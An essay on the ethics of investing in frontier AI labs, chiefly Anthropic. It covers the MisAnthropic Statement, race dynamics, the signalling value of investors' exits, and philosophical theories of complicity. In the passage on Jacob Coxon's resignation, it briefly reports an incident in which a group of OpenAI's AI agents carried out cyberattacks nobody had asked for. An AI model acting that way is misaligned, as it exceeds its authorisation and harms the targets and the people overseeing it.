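On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but is racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

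They included Oliver Hart, a co-author of *Exit vs. Voice*, and Bill McKibben, who helped to start the campaign for fossil-fuel divestment. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that safety researchers and open-source advocates had signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The text they signed doesn't ask anyone to sell shares or refuse to buy them.

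Constantin reported that CAIS supported the statement with three charges against Anthropic. CAIS said the company warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, which fits what Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's registration statement. CAIS also said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and, in February, had dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

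In the new policy, Anthropic defended the February change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Futurism). That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promises. Anyone who invested or took a job because of those promises was relying on something the company could withdraw. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the industry, describes Anthropic as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

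The statement didn't visibly put off buyers. The price they paid valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and by the end of the first day's trading it was worth about $1.76 trillion. Nolan reported nine days later that its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, though nothing links the fall to the statement. If buyers ignored 1,000 people warning that Anthropic was unsafe, they probably weren't buying because they thought it was safe. This suggests that by 2026 a cautious investor's reputation did little to help a lab raise money, however much it had helped in 2021.

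### Whether a new lab makes its rivals hurry

The claim that investors speed the race doesn't depend on anyone being reassured about the lab's safety. An investor helps a lab start or grow, and the lab's rivals respond to the stronger competitor by spending more or releasing models sooner, with less time for testing. Good evidence for this would be a rival changing its plans because of something the lab did.

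OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a very clear case of a lab speeding up the race, though OpenAI was not a lab that its backers had chosen for its caution. Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red". They announced a competing chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and merged the company's two main AI research groups in April 2023. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to offer Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic therefore didn't start this stage of the race, though its restraint did nothing to prevent it.

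Critics of the safety movement argue that it began speeding up the race earlier, when people worried about AI helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been important in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know what led to OpenAI's founding.

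Anthropic's founders also advanced the technology before they left OpenAI. By Anthropic's account, members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and led the training of GPT-3. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei urged OpenAI to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. The lead was supposed to leave time for safety work, but competitors learned from it what to build.

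The usual answer is that others would have built these systems anyway, because Google's researchers had published the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017 and computing power was getting cheaper every year. Hao disputes this, arguing that no other company or investor put huge sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. Both views could be partly right, since someone else might have done it later. For example, if there had been a 70 percent chance that another lab would reach the same point one year later and a 30 percent chance that it would take three years, the average delay would have been 1.6 years (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3).

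The disagreement is mainly about whether such a delay matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, bringing the technology forward by 1.6 years seems dangerous. But Amodei thinks extra time was much less useful in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them for the dangers of later ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and hire people who understood AI, which didn't require powerful models.

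The claim that investors speed the race is therefore strongest against those who founded or first funded a lab. The hypothetical fund's $1 billion might pay for a few days of extra spending, which rivals would hardly notice.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls it a "real tension" that a leading company such as Anthropic can do more to pull others towards good practice but also speeds everyone up. He thinks the tradeoff has been worth it, and his standard is that Anthropic should make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

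Anthropic made the original case in a 2023 essay, on research grounds. It argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in models near human ability, that certain safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone needs to run them to prove it. The company conceded that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, replied that the result still looked like an accelerated race, and wanted Anthropic to make slowing that race a top priority.

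Amodei also argues that a careful lab raises standards at other companies, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to join. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The history of safety policies gives this some support. In September 2023, Anthropic published rules that called for stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have done so without Anthropic's example. And if competitors copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules, they may also copy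 it when it loosens them, as it did in February 2026.

A more recent example is Amodei's commitment in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic, without waiting for other companies. He points out that a White House accord later that month recommended similar steps across the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious of Amodei's wider plan because the company asking everyone to slow down was the one in the lead. A general slowdown could protect that lead, even if Amodei is sincere. Giving evaluators access doesn't protect anyone's lead, so that commitment is better evidence of good faith than the call for a slowdown.

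A lab at the frontier can also tell governments what its models can do. Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would cover risk assessment, testing and evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic's record on particular bills is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove parts of SB 1047, a safety bill, including enforcement before harm had occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law.

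Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which leaked in October 2026, was more controversial. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he thought it stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he could not clearly call it better than no new law at all. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people read a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. If a careful company's draft becomes the starting point for compromise, the company's good name can weaken the final law.

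An investor's view of this depends largely on how hard they think it is to control advanced AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is a great company if its kind of careful engineering can solve the problem, but that everyone's prospects are grim if it can't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Anthropic said in 2023 that if safety proved unsolvable, its job would be to show this and sound the alarm, and Amodei still says the company would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely. An investor who fears that AI can't be made safe is relying on that promise, though Anthropic has already withdrawn a related one.

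### Whether owning shares softens criticism

An investor with a large stake in a lab loses money by frightening other people about it. The hypothetical fund's 8 percent is worth $14.4 billion, so a public warning that lowered the lab's value by just 1 percent would cost it $144 million. The managers might also lose their access to the founders, some of whom may be friends. They might avoid these losses without lying, by waiting for better evidence, choosing a milder word or raising the matter in private.

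Medicine has better evidence on whether money sways judgment than finance or AI does. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Obviously worse methods didn't explain the difference. Money can evidently influence careful people, although an investor who publicly opposes AI racing may resist that influence better than a researcher whose next grant depends on a favourable result.

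For AI labs, a good test would compare what investors said before and after they invested, and include similar people who never did, but only individual cases are available. Tallinn kept funding and running campaigns after he backed Anthropic, and two leaders of the institute he co-founded signed the MisAnthropic Statement. His stake clearly didn't silence his colleagues, but no one can know whether he would have said more without it.

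The money can also reach people who own no shares. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, which many safety organisations have depended on. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the groups now offering to inspect the labs belong to the same small world of funders and employers. He cites Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropy with an AI programme. People also move from funders to labs. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing, though he was speaking only for himself.

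These ties could give people a reason to hold back, but they don't show that anyone did. Adler, who passed on the remark about Anthropic getting everyone killed, co-founded Guidelight. CAIS received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 and still organised the campaign against Anthropic.

Some safety groups were reportedly reluctant to sign the statement, as the capture claim would predict. But a group could also refuse because it thought the text was unfair to the most careful of the leading labs, didn't want its name next to accelerationists', or needed Anthropic's cooperation for its research. The reluctance would be stronger evidence of capture if it came mainly from groups with Anthropic shareholders among their donors, but no one has published that comparison.

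### How leaving in public could create stigma

If a respected investor's arrival can make a lab look safer, their departure might make it look more dangerous. The best-known version of this argument is *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), by Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury at Oxford. They expected selling shares to do little direct financial damage to fossil-fuel companies, but thought stigma would do more, because people would see the companies as disreputable and avoid them.

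In their account, divestment campaigns usually begin with religious groups and others with a strong moral objection. Universities and cities join later, which makes the objection respectable, and then some large mainstream investors follow. By then a company may struggle to recruit good staff. Suppliers and customers may avoid it, and politicians find it easier to vote against the industry. Investors who expect new restrictions will then pay less for the company's future profits. Most of the harm to the company comes from other people's reactions, so it matters little who bought the shares.

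A frontier lab may be more vulnerable to stigma than an oil company. It depends on a fairly small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that they care how a lab behaves. A well-known investor's exit would give them a reason to turn down an offer. But if only one lab is stigmatized, staff and customers may just move to a rival, which could well be less careful. Stigma attached to the whole industry could slow it down.

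### Tests of the stigma theory

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury found that nearly every divestment campaign they reviewed, including those on tobacco and South Africa, had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws. But divestment may not have caused those laws, because public anger can produce both. Some tobacco laws also came before divestment. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, and Harvard did not sell its tobacco shares until 1990.

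In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015, when McKibben's campaign took off. Ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax and a limit on total emissions, became more prominent as the campaign grew. They explain this as a "radical flank" effect, in which an extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. The study didn't measure whether readers' beliefs changed, and other climate news in those years could have had the same effect on coverage. The equivalent for AI would be an investor's exit that persuaded nobody else to sell but made compulsory safety testing seem moderate.

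Evidence on lenders is mixed. In *Does the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement Impact New Oil and Gas Fundraising?* (2021), Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues studied 33 countries between 2000 and 2015 and found that oil and gas companies raised less new money where more investors had pledged to divest. But banks in those countries financed more oil and gas abroad, so part of the money just moved to other countries. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found a larger effect for coal in *Can Finance Save the World?* (2022). Coal companies whose banks had adopted strict exit policies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. But banks may have adopted those policies because coal was already losing money to gas and solar power. Coal companies also had few other lenders, whereas frontier labs have more willing investors than shares to sell.

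Stigma can also backfire. In 2021 Texas passed a law requiring state funds to sell their holdings in financial firms that boycotted energy companies. Politicians who see AI as a contest with China might react the same way to a boycott of American labs.

### Why a quiet sale tells outsiders almost nothing

An exit that nobody hears about can't have any of these effects. Even if outsiders hear of a sale, they can't tell why it happened. Investors sell to pay debts, to return money to clients or because they think the price is too high. For example, nobody took the FTX estate's sale of its Anthropic shares as a warning about the lab.

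How much an event should change an outsider's mind depends on how much likelier it is if the lab has a hidden safety problem than if it doesn't. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if there is a problem ÷ chance if there is none)

Suppose an outsider sees a 20 percent chance, or odds of 0.25, that a lab is hiding a serious problem. All the figures here are made up, but they illustrate how much the kind of event matters.

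| What the outsider sees | Chance if there is a problem | Chance if there is none | New estimate of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor sells without explanation | 30 percent | 25 percent | 23 percent |
| Known critics publish another open letter | 80 percent | 60 percent | 25 percent |
| A well-informed investor gives up a valuable stake and says why | 10 percent | 1 percent | 71 percent |

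Critics publish letters about both careful and careless labs, so an outsider learns little from one more. Many distinguished people signed the MisAnthropic Statement, but few of them had seen inside Anthropic, and accelerationists and safety campaigners presumably signed for different reasons. The public exit is much more informative because it would rarely happen unless there was a problem. But it would be rare even then, so its absence is only slightly reassuring. If no such investor has left, the estimate falls only from 20 percent to about 18.5.

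### When an insider's exit would tell the public more than a letter

One employee's resignation shows that an informed exit can draw public attention to AI's dangers. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a widely shared post that he had left his research job at Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to the danger then surged, and that AI companies' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown in the following days. Amodei published his first essay within the week, but he gave other reasons for it, citing faster progress and an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Politicians abroad were also taking up the subject. The British minister Darren Jones calls for a treaty on superintelligence in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest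 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Coxon was convincing because he had worked inside the company and gave up his job to speak, though he was much less famous than many of the people who signed the November statement. An investor's exit would be convincing for the same reasons, especially if the investor had sat in board meetings or read the safety reports, had defended the lab until recently and stood to lose money by leaving. A pension fund with a tiny stake and no private information would achieve little more by selling than by writing a letter.

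Leaving a lab sends a weaker message when the investor has other motives. Musk, for example, left OpenAI after a failed bid for control. An investor who cites conscience but sells after the share price has multiplied may be cashing in. They would be easier to believe if they sold at a loss or gave the proceeds away.

The investor also has to say something that others can check. Journalists and regulators can investigate a claim that the lab skipped a particular test before a release, but "I no longer trust the management" gives them nothing specific to look into. Confidentiality agreements may forbid the investor from disclosing such details. California's SB 53 protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but not investors.

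If a director of an American listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must report this publicly within four business days and attach any letter the director wrote about it. Anthropic has had to follow that rule since its listing, so an investor's representative on its board could put a specific objection on the public record by resigning, without the investor selling any shares.

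## Complicity: whether staying is wrong even if it helps

Some people sell their shares in AI companies without expecting the sale to change anything. In *Ethical AI investments?*, an online forum discussion, a small investor describes selling Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The investor didn't expect this to slow AI down but didn't want to invest in the end of humanity. Another participant estimated very roughly that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares might cut the company's AI spending by $500. A third also thought the effect was tiny, but felt it was wrong to profit from actions that might destroy humanity.

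If that feeling is right, an investor may have a duty to leave even when leaving achieves nothing, and perhaps even when staying would do some good. The wrong would be complicity, meaning moral responsibility for knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a contribution has to make a difference to count, and whether owning a share contributes to anything.

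### Taking part without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed a theory of complicity for harms that many people cause together. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, puts the number of planes at 1,000 and points out that 999 would have killed just as many people, so each crew could truthfully say that it made no difference. If people are responsible only for harm they could have changed, none of the crews was responsible for the deaths.

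Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, rejects that conclusion. He holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it, whatever difference they made. They need only mean to do their part in what the group is doing, even if they don't want the result. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, gives the example of an employee who cares only about her job and salary but still helps her company reach its goals.

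Being accountable in this sense means that an airman owes something that a person who stayed at home does not, such as regret, self-examination or support for peace with Germany after the war. It doesn't make every airman a murderer. An investor might owe the public an explanation, or owe victims some of the profits. According to Smith, Kutz thinks shareholders should pay for damage that their company can't afford to repair.

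Under this theory, the hypothetical fund is answerable for what its lab does, even if other investors would have replaced all of its money. But the fund may not have to sell, because someone can take part in a wrong, have to answer for it, and still have a good enough reason for taking part.

Smith thinks Kutz misapplies his own theory to shareholders. Most shareholders buy from other investors, so Smith argues that they take part in the stock market rather than in the companies whose shares they hold. In Smith's view, they are responsible only for what they gain from wrongdoing, and should use those gains to help remedy it. That seems fair for someone whose pension fund tracks an index, but less convincing for the hypothetical fund, which chose this lab and has a director on its board.

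### How Lepora and Goodin grade complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin require more than Kutz does for a contribution to count as complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could have caused, someone else's wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. Someone whose involvement could not have affected the wrong is not complicit, however bad it looks.

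The words "could have caused" matter for investors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, describes a back-up assassin who never fires because the main one succeeds. The back-up is still complicit, because the main assassin might have missed. Similarly, an investor whose money turned out to be replaceable may still be complicit, because the replacement investors might have lost interest.

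The summary gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P)

The table scores the fund from 0 to 1 on each factor, assuming that the fund joins the new round and that the lab does wrong by running a serious risk of catastrophe. The scores are only illustrative.

| Factor | The fund's position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B: how bad the lab's wrong is | The harm would be enormous but may never happen | 0.9 |
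| R: how responsible the fund is for contributing | It invests freely and knows its money helps, but isn't sure the lab is doing wrong | 0.8 |
| C: how much it contributes | It supplies a twentieth of the round and has one vote on the board | 0.2 |
| P: how far it shares the lab's purpose | It wants the lab to succeed, but not to be reckless | 0.2 |

The fund scores about 0.30 out of a possible 2 (0.144 + 0.16). If it refused to invest but kept its shares and seat, its contribution score might fall to 0.1 and its total to 0.23. If it invested but fought hard against reckless releases, its shared-purpose score might fall to 0.05 and its total to 0.18. With these numbers, opposing recklessness reduces the fund's blame more than withholding $1 billion does. Different scores could reverse that result, but under the formula, an investor who contributes little can still deserve blame for wanting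 the wrong thing.

A contribution scores higher if it comes shortly before the harm, if nobody can undo it, or if the contributor helped make the plan. The fund didn't plan the lab's strategy, but its director may vote on a release days before it happens. The fund can't take back money that the lab has already spent on training, so selling its shares would end its involvement without undoing its past contribution.

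The responsibility factor can also be zero. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame. The fund's managers have no comparable excuse, though an employee who must join her employer's pension scheme comes closer to having one.

Lepora and Goodin don't think complicity is always wrong overall. Slim, reviewing their book in 2013, cites Oskar Schindler, who did business with the Nazis and helped their war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong may be the best thing to do in a bad situation. But they want people to admit that the lesser evil is still an evil, and to recognise early that they have "a case to answer". Investors misunderstand the charge of complicity if they say they aren't involved because they're among the good ones. They can instead argue that their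 complicity is justified because staying lets them help, and others may ask for evidence of that.

### Whether owning shares is wrong in itself

Irvine (1987), in *The ethics of investing*, argued that investing in an evil company is not always wrong, and that when it is, the wrong lies in enabling what the company does rather than in profiting from it. His test is whether this sort of investment, if many people made it, would enable others to do wrong. An investor can't pass by pointing out that one purchase makes no difference, because the test applies to everyone's purchases together.

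A frontier lab could not exist without investors, so investing in one clearly enables its work. Whether that means enabling a wrong depends on what one thinks of the lab. Larmer (1997), in *The Ethics of Investing*, objected that Irvine's test presupposes the principle it was meant to replace, since an investor has to decide that a company is evil before worrying about enabling it. People who disagree about investing in Anthropic often hold the same view of complicity but judge the company differently.

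The philosopher Martin Sandbu doubted in 2012 that enabling was the right test. In a large market, no single investor enables a company to do anything. If enabling were what mattered, people who bought newly issued BP shares decades ago would be more responsible for the company's 2010 oil spill than those who owned shares when it happened, which is hard to believe. Sandbu argued that shareholders are responsible because the managers act on their behalf. Lenders have only a contract with the company, so they bear less responsibility. By this reasoning, Amazon's shares in Anthropic implicate it more than its convertible notes do, until it converts the notes into shares.

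Sandbu's point about large markets doesn't apply to the early funding of AI labs, when a few backers supplied much of the money. Those backers may be responsible both because they enabled the labs and because the labs act on their behalf.

Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, draws the strictest conclusion from the idea that companies act for their shareholders. He argues that it is wrong to buy shares in a persistently misbehaving company unless the buyer is able and willing to stop the misbehaviour. In his view, people should not let others carry on a series of wrongs on their behalf when they can prevent it, and a company's board pursues its goals on behalf of every shareholder, even those who vote against it. A small shareholder usually can't stop the wrongs, but she can stop them from being done in her name by not owning the shares.

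In Langtry's view, writing to the board doesn't absolve a shareholder of complicity. Suppose Alice tells an agent to buy her a luxury car and the agent picks a Jaguar. Alice never approved a Jaguar, but the agent still bought it on her behalf. In the same way, a shareholder who tells the board to behave well has still appointed it to run the business. Langtry admits that some readers will think shareholders can avoid complicity by taking active steps to distance themselves, but regards even this weaker conclusion as substantial.

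Langtry makes an exception for an investor who buys a large holding to end the bad conduct within a reasonable time. The hypothetical fund may not qualify, since the other directors can outvote its own. But he also asks whether other shareholders would join in and have a reasonable chance of success, so the fund's managers ought to find out before they leave or claim the exception.

His argument fits the leading labs less well than it fits ordinary companies. He says the board acts for shareholders partly because they elect its members and can remove them. Outside shareholders in the leading labs have little or no such power, so it is harder to say that the board acts on their behalf. Langtry could reply that anyone who buys such shares accepts the board that comes with them. If that reply fails, investors without votes are less complicit, but they also lose the usual justification for staying,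 because they have so little influence.

Unlike Langtry's Alice, private investors can negotiate before they pay and write into the contract what the lab may not do with their money. A lab that broke such a term would be acting against the investor's instructions in a much stronger sense than a company that ignores a letter.

The philosopher Avery Kolers reached a less severe conclusion from a similar starting point. He argued that ordinary forms of investment are so widespread, and involve investors in so much wrongdoing, that investors seem to have a duty to withdraw altogether. But he thought that in some circumstances activist shareholders could do worthwhile work within a flawed system. This defence applies to investors who stay to press for moral change, but not to those who merely hope the company will improve.

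### The moral case against fossil-fuel shares

Philosophers have applied these ideas most fully to fossil fuels. Torcello, in *The Acceleration of Global Warming as Crime Against Humanity*, argues that corporate and political policies which foreseeably speed up warming are crimes against humanity, and that investors must therefore divest to avoid complicity. On this view, investors must sell whether or not doing so lowers anyone's emissions. Moss (2017), in *The Morality of Divestment*, also thinks the moral case for divestment is strong, but warns that some arguments for it are better than others.

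Lenferna's *Betting on Climate Failure* argues that someone who expects fossil-fuel shares to do well is in effect betting that climate policy will fail. If the world is going to keep warming below two degrees, the market overvalues fossil-fuel companies, because they won't be able to sell all the fuel they own. Many people would find this bet shameful to make, even if it has no influence on the result.

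An investor in AI is in a different position, because nobody would profit if AI killed everyone. The lab's shares do best if it builds powerful models and nothing terrible happens, which is also what a worried investor wants. But the shares would probably fall if governments imposed a long pause. An investor who thinks the world needs a pause therefore has a financial interest in avoiding one, and this part of Lenferna's argument also applies to AI.

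Torcello's argument applies to AI labs only if the harm they might cause is foreseeable in the same way. Oil warms the planet when customers use it as intended, whereas a lab's customers mostly use its models harmlessly, and the catastrophe people fear would be an accident, a crime or a loss of control.

### "Someone else would fund it"

An act isn't permissible just because someone else would otherwise do it, though investors in AI often defend themselves by saying that the lab would have got the money anyway. Suppose a gang offers to pay a contract killer for a murder and, if he refuses, will hire someone else to commit it at the same time. Almost everyone thinks the killer must still refuse, even though the victim would die either way.

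The best reply is that the killer does the wrong himself and means to do it, while an investor makes a distant contribution to a company that also does useful things. If the only objection to an act is the harm that follows from it, it surely matters how likely that harm is to happen anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams published a closer comparison in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research further. Many readers have thought that George should accept, but Williams thought this was far from obvious, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

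George's defence depends on his doing the job differently from his rival. If he worked just as hard on the weapons, his only defence would be that he needed the salary. Similarly, an investor needs to point to something it does that the next investor wouldn't, such as asking for test results or voting against a rushed release. High replacement rates show at most that the investment did little extra harm, which isn't a positive reason to make it. Another manufacturer could have run Schindler's factory, but people honour him because he protected his workers, which another owner probably wouldn't have done.

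### Investors who reason alike

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at about $1 billion. In 2025, when Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $170 billion, he explained online that he had wanted to avoid contributing to the risk of human extinction. He also did not want to signal that another lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. As he recalled, investors like him would have had no votes, because the manager of a pooled investment vehicle would have held them.

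Jaan Tallinn, who did invest, responded to Dai's account in another discussion. He said critics usually implied, wrongly, that AI progress would be much slower without his money. But he accepted that their criticism was fair by the standard of functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way.

Suppose ten worried investors are each considering putting $100 million into a lab. If only one refuses, others would replace 90 percent of that investor's money, so the lab would lose $10 million. If all ten refuse, others might replace only half of the $1 billion, so the lab would lose $500 million, or $50 million per investor. Each investor can correctly say that refusing alone achieves little, but if all ten invest for that reason, the lab gets $500 million more than if they had all refused.

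Dai answered that he did not endorse using the theory here. He suspected that people's values and beliefs differ so much that one person's decision is linked to hardly anyone else's, except perhaps those of that person's copies in other universes. He had refused mainly because he didn't want to signal approval, take part in something he thought dangerous, or become biased in Anthropic's favour. Tallinn apologised for misdescribing Dai's view but still thought he and Dai were similar enough for the argument to apply, so he granted a stronger objection than Dai had made.

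Dai is probably right that one investor's private reasoning doesn't determine what others do. But Irvine's test raises the same worry in ordinary moral terms, without an unusual decision theory, and a small group of investors who know one another can agree to refuse. Tallinn mentioned that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed policies similar to his.

That policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. Tallinn argued that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. This fits Smith's view that shareholders should use their gains to put wrongs right. However, Tallinn conceded that the policy works badly if dangerous AI comes very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. The money has to reduce the risk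 beforehand, because nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction.

### When the wrong is a risk

Investors can be complicit only if the lab does something wrong, but putting people at risk can be wrong even if no one is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed, and so has a friend who lent him the car knowing he was drunk. Likewise, if a frontier lab is gambling with everyone's lives, its investors are already complicit, even if the lab never causes a catastrophe.

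Putting other people at risk isn't always wrong, since even sober drivers do it. Societies tend to accept risks that are small, come with reasonable precautions and benefit the people exposed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated 1 in 10,000 a year as roughly the highest tolerable chance of death for members of the public when an industry imposes the risk on them. Even that limit seems too high for a danger that would kill everybody at once, because it would amount to an average of about 800,000 deaths a year worldwide.

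Some estimates of the risk from AI are well above this limit. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw about a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. Suppose a tenth of that, 2.5 percent, is the chance of human extinction, spread evenly over 20 years. The yearly chance is then about 1 in 800. If five labs contributed equally, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 4,000 a year, two and a half times the British limit. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower would find it tolerable by that standard and would have little reason to talk of complicity.

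The possible benefits of AI make it harder to judge whether staying is wrong. People who live near a factory usually gain little from its fumes, whereas the people exposed to the danger from AI might also get cures for their diseases. But nobody asked them whether they accepted the exchange. Many of the benefits would still arrive if the labs moved more slowly, so the fair comparison is between the danger a delay would remove and the benefits it would postpone. A patient who will die next year without a new treatment, however, would lose the benefit entirely.

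In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a large benefit can justify the contribution without making it innocent. The fund is less to blame because its managers don't know that the lab is doing wrong, but ignorance would be a poor excuse if they could have learned more by asking. The fund has a director who can request the safety tests, so choosing not to read them would not excuse its ignorance.

### Why influence raises the stakes of staying

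The fund's board seat makes staying more useful, but it also makes the fund easier to blame if it does nothing. *Does Control Make a Difference?* (Crowe, 2012) argues that moral principles support making at least some shareholders liable for a company's wrongs, but not all of them in proportion to their holdings. Crowe bases liability on how much control each shareholder has. A saver whose pension includes a few dollars' worth of a lab has almost no influence over it, and it would be strange to hold her as responsible, dollar for dollar, as an investor who sits on the board.

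American criminal law takes a similar approach to executives. *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* defends a doctrine under which an executive can be guilty of a company's offence because she had the authority to prevent it and didn't, even if she took no part. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, over rats in one of its warehouses. The doctrine is controversial and doesn't apply to investors merely because they own shares. UN and OECD standards for business also link what a company should do about harm with the leverage it has.

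Suppose the hypothetical lab's seven directors are voting on whether to release a model before outside evaluators have finished testing it. If the release passes four to three with the fund's director in favour, that director's vote was essential, and the fund is close to being a principal in whatever follows. If the director votes against and loses six to one, the fund has at least used the influence that was its reason for staying. If the director votes in favour because the outcome is already certain, the fund is using the replaceability excuse again, this time to justify a vote.

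An investor who justifies staying by citing their influence needs a record of using it. A fund that has held a board seat for five years without opposing the lab's management may have been persuading people privately, or it may just have been collecting returns. If the fund's managers can't say which decisions they tried to change, the second explanation is more likely.

### Clean hands and abandoned posts

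Critics often say that people who leave on principle care more about their own purity than about the result. The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Philosophy Professors Discuss Morality of Divestment* reports that a philosopher named Thomason raised this worry at Swarthmore College, where students wanted the endowment out of fossil fuels. She said that an empty gesture might let people "shirk responsibility". An investor who sells, feels better and stops thinking about AI would be an example.

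Lepora and Goodin examine a much harder choice between leaving and staying. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled to refugee camps across the border, took control of them and diverted some of the aid. MSF's French section left the camps in late 1994 because it was unwilling to keep strengthening the killers. Other sections stayed into 1995 because the camps also held sick people who had killed nobody. Those who left thought their aid was helping the killers prepare for another war, and those who stayed thought their patients would suffer without them, so neither group was merely protecting its conscience.

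Leaving can amount to abandoning a post, but only if the person had one. The small investor who sold Google and Nvidia gave up negligible influence, so nobody lost any protection. A director who joined a lab's board promising to watch over safety has made a commitment, and staff may have raised fewer concerns because they trusted that someone was watching. If the director leaves and the seat goes to someone who never asks about safety, those staff are worse off. The case for staying weakens once the other directors have stopped listening, because the director can no longer do the job.

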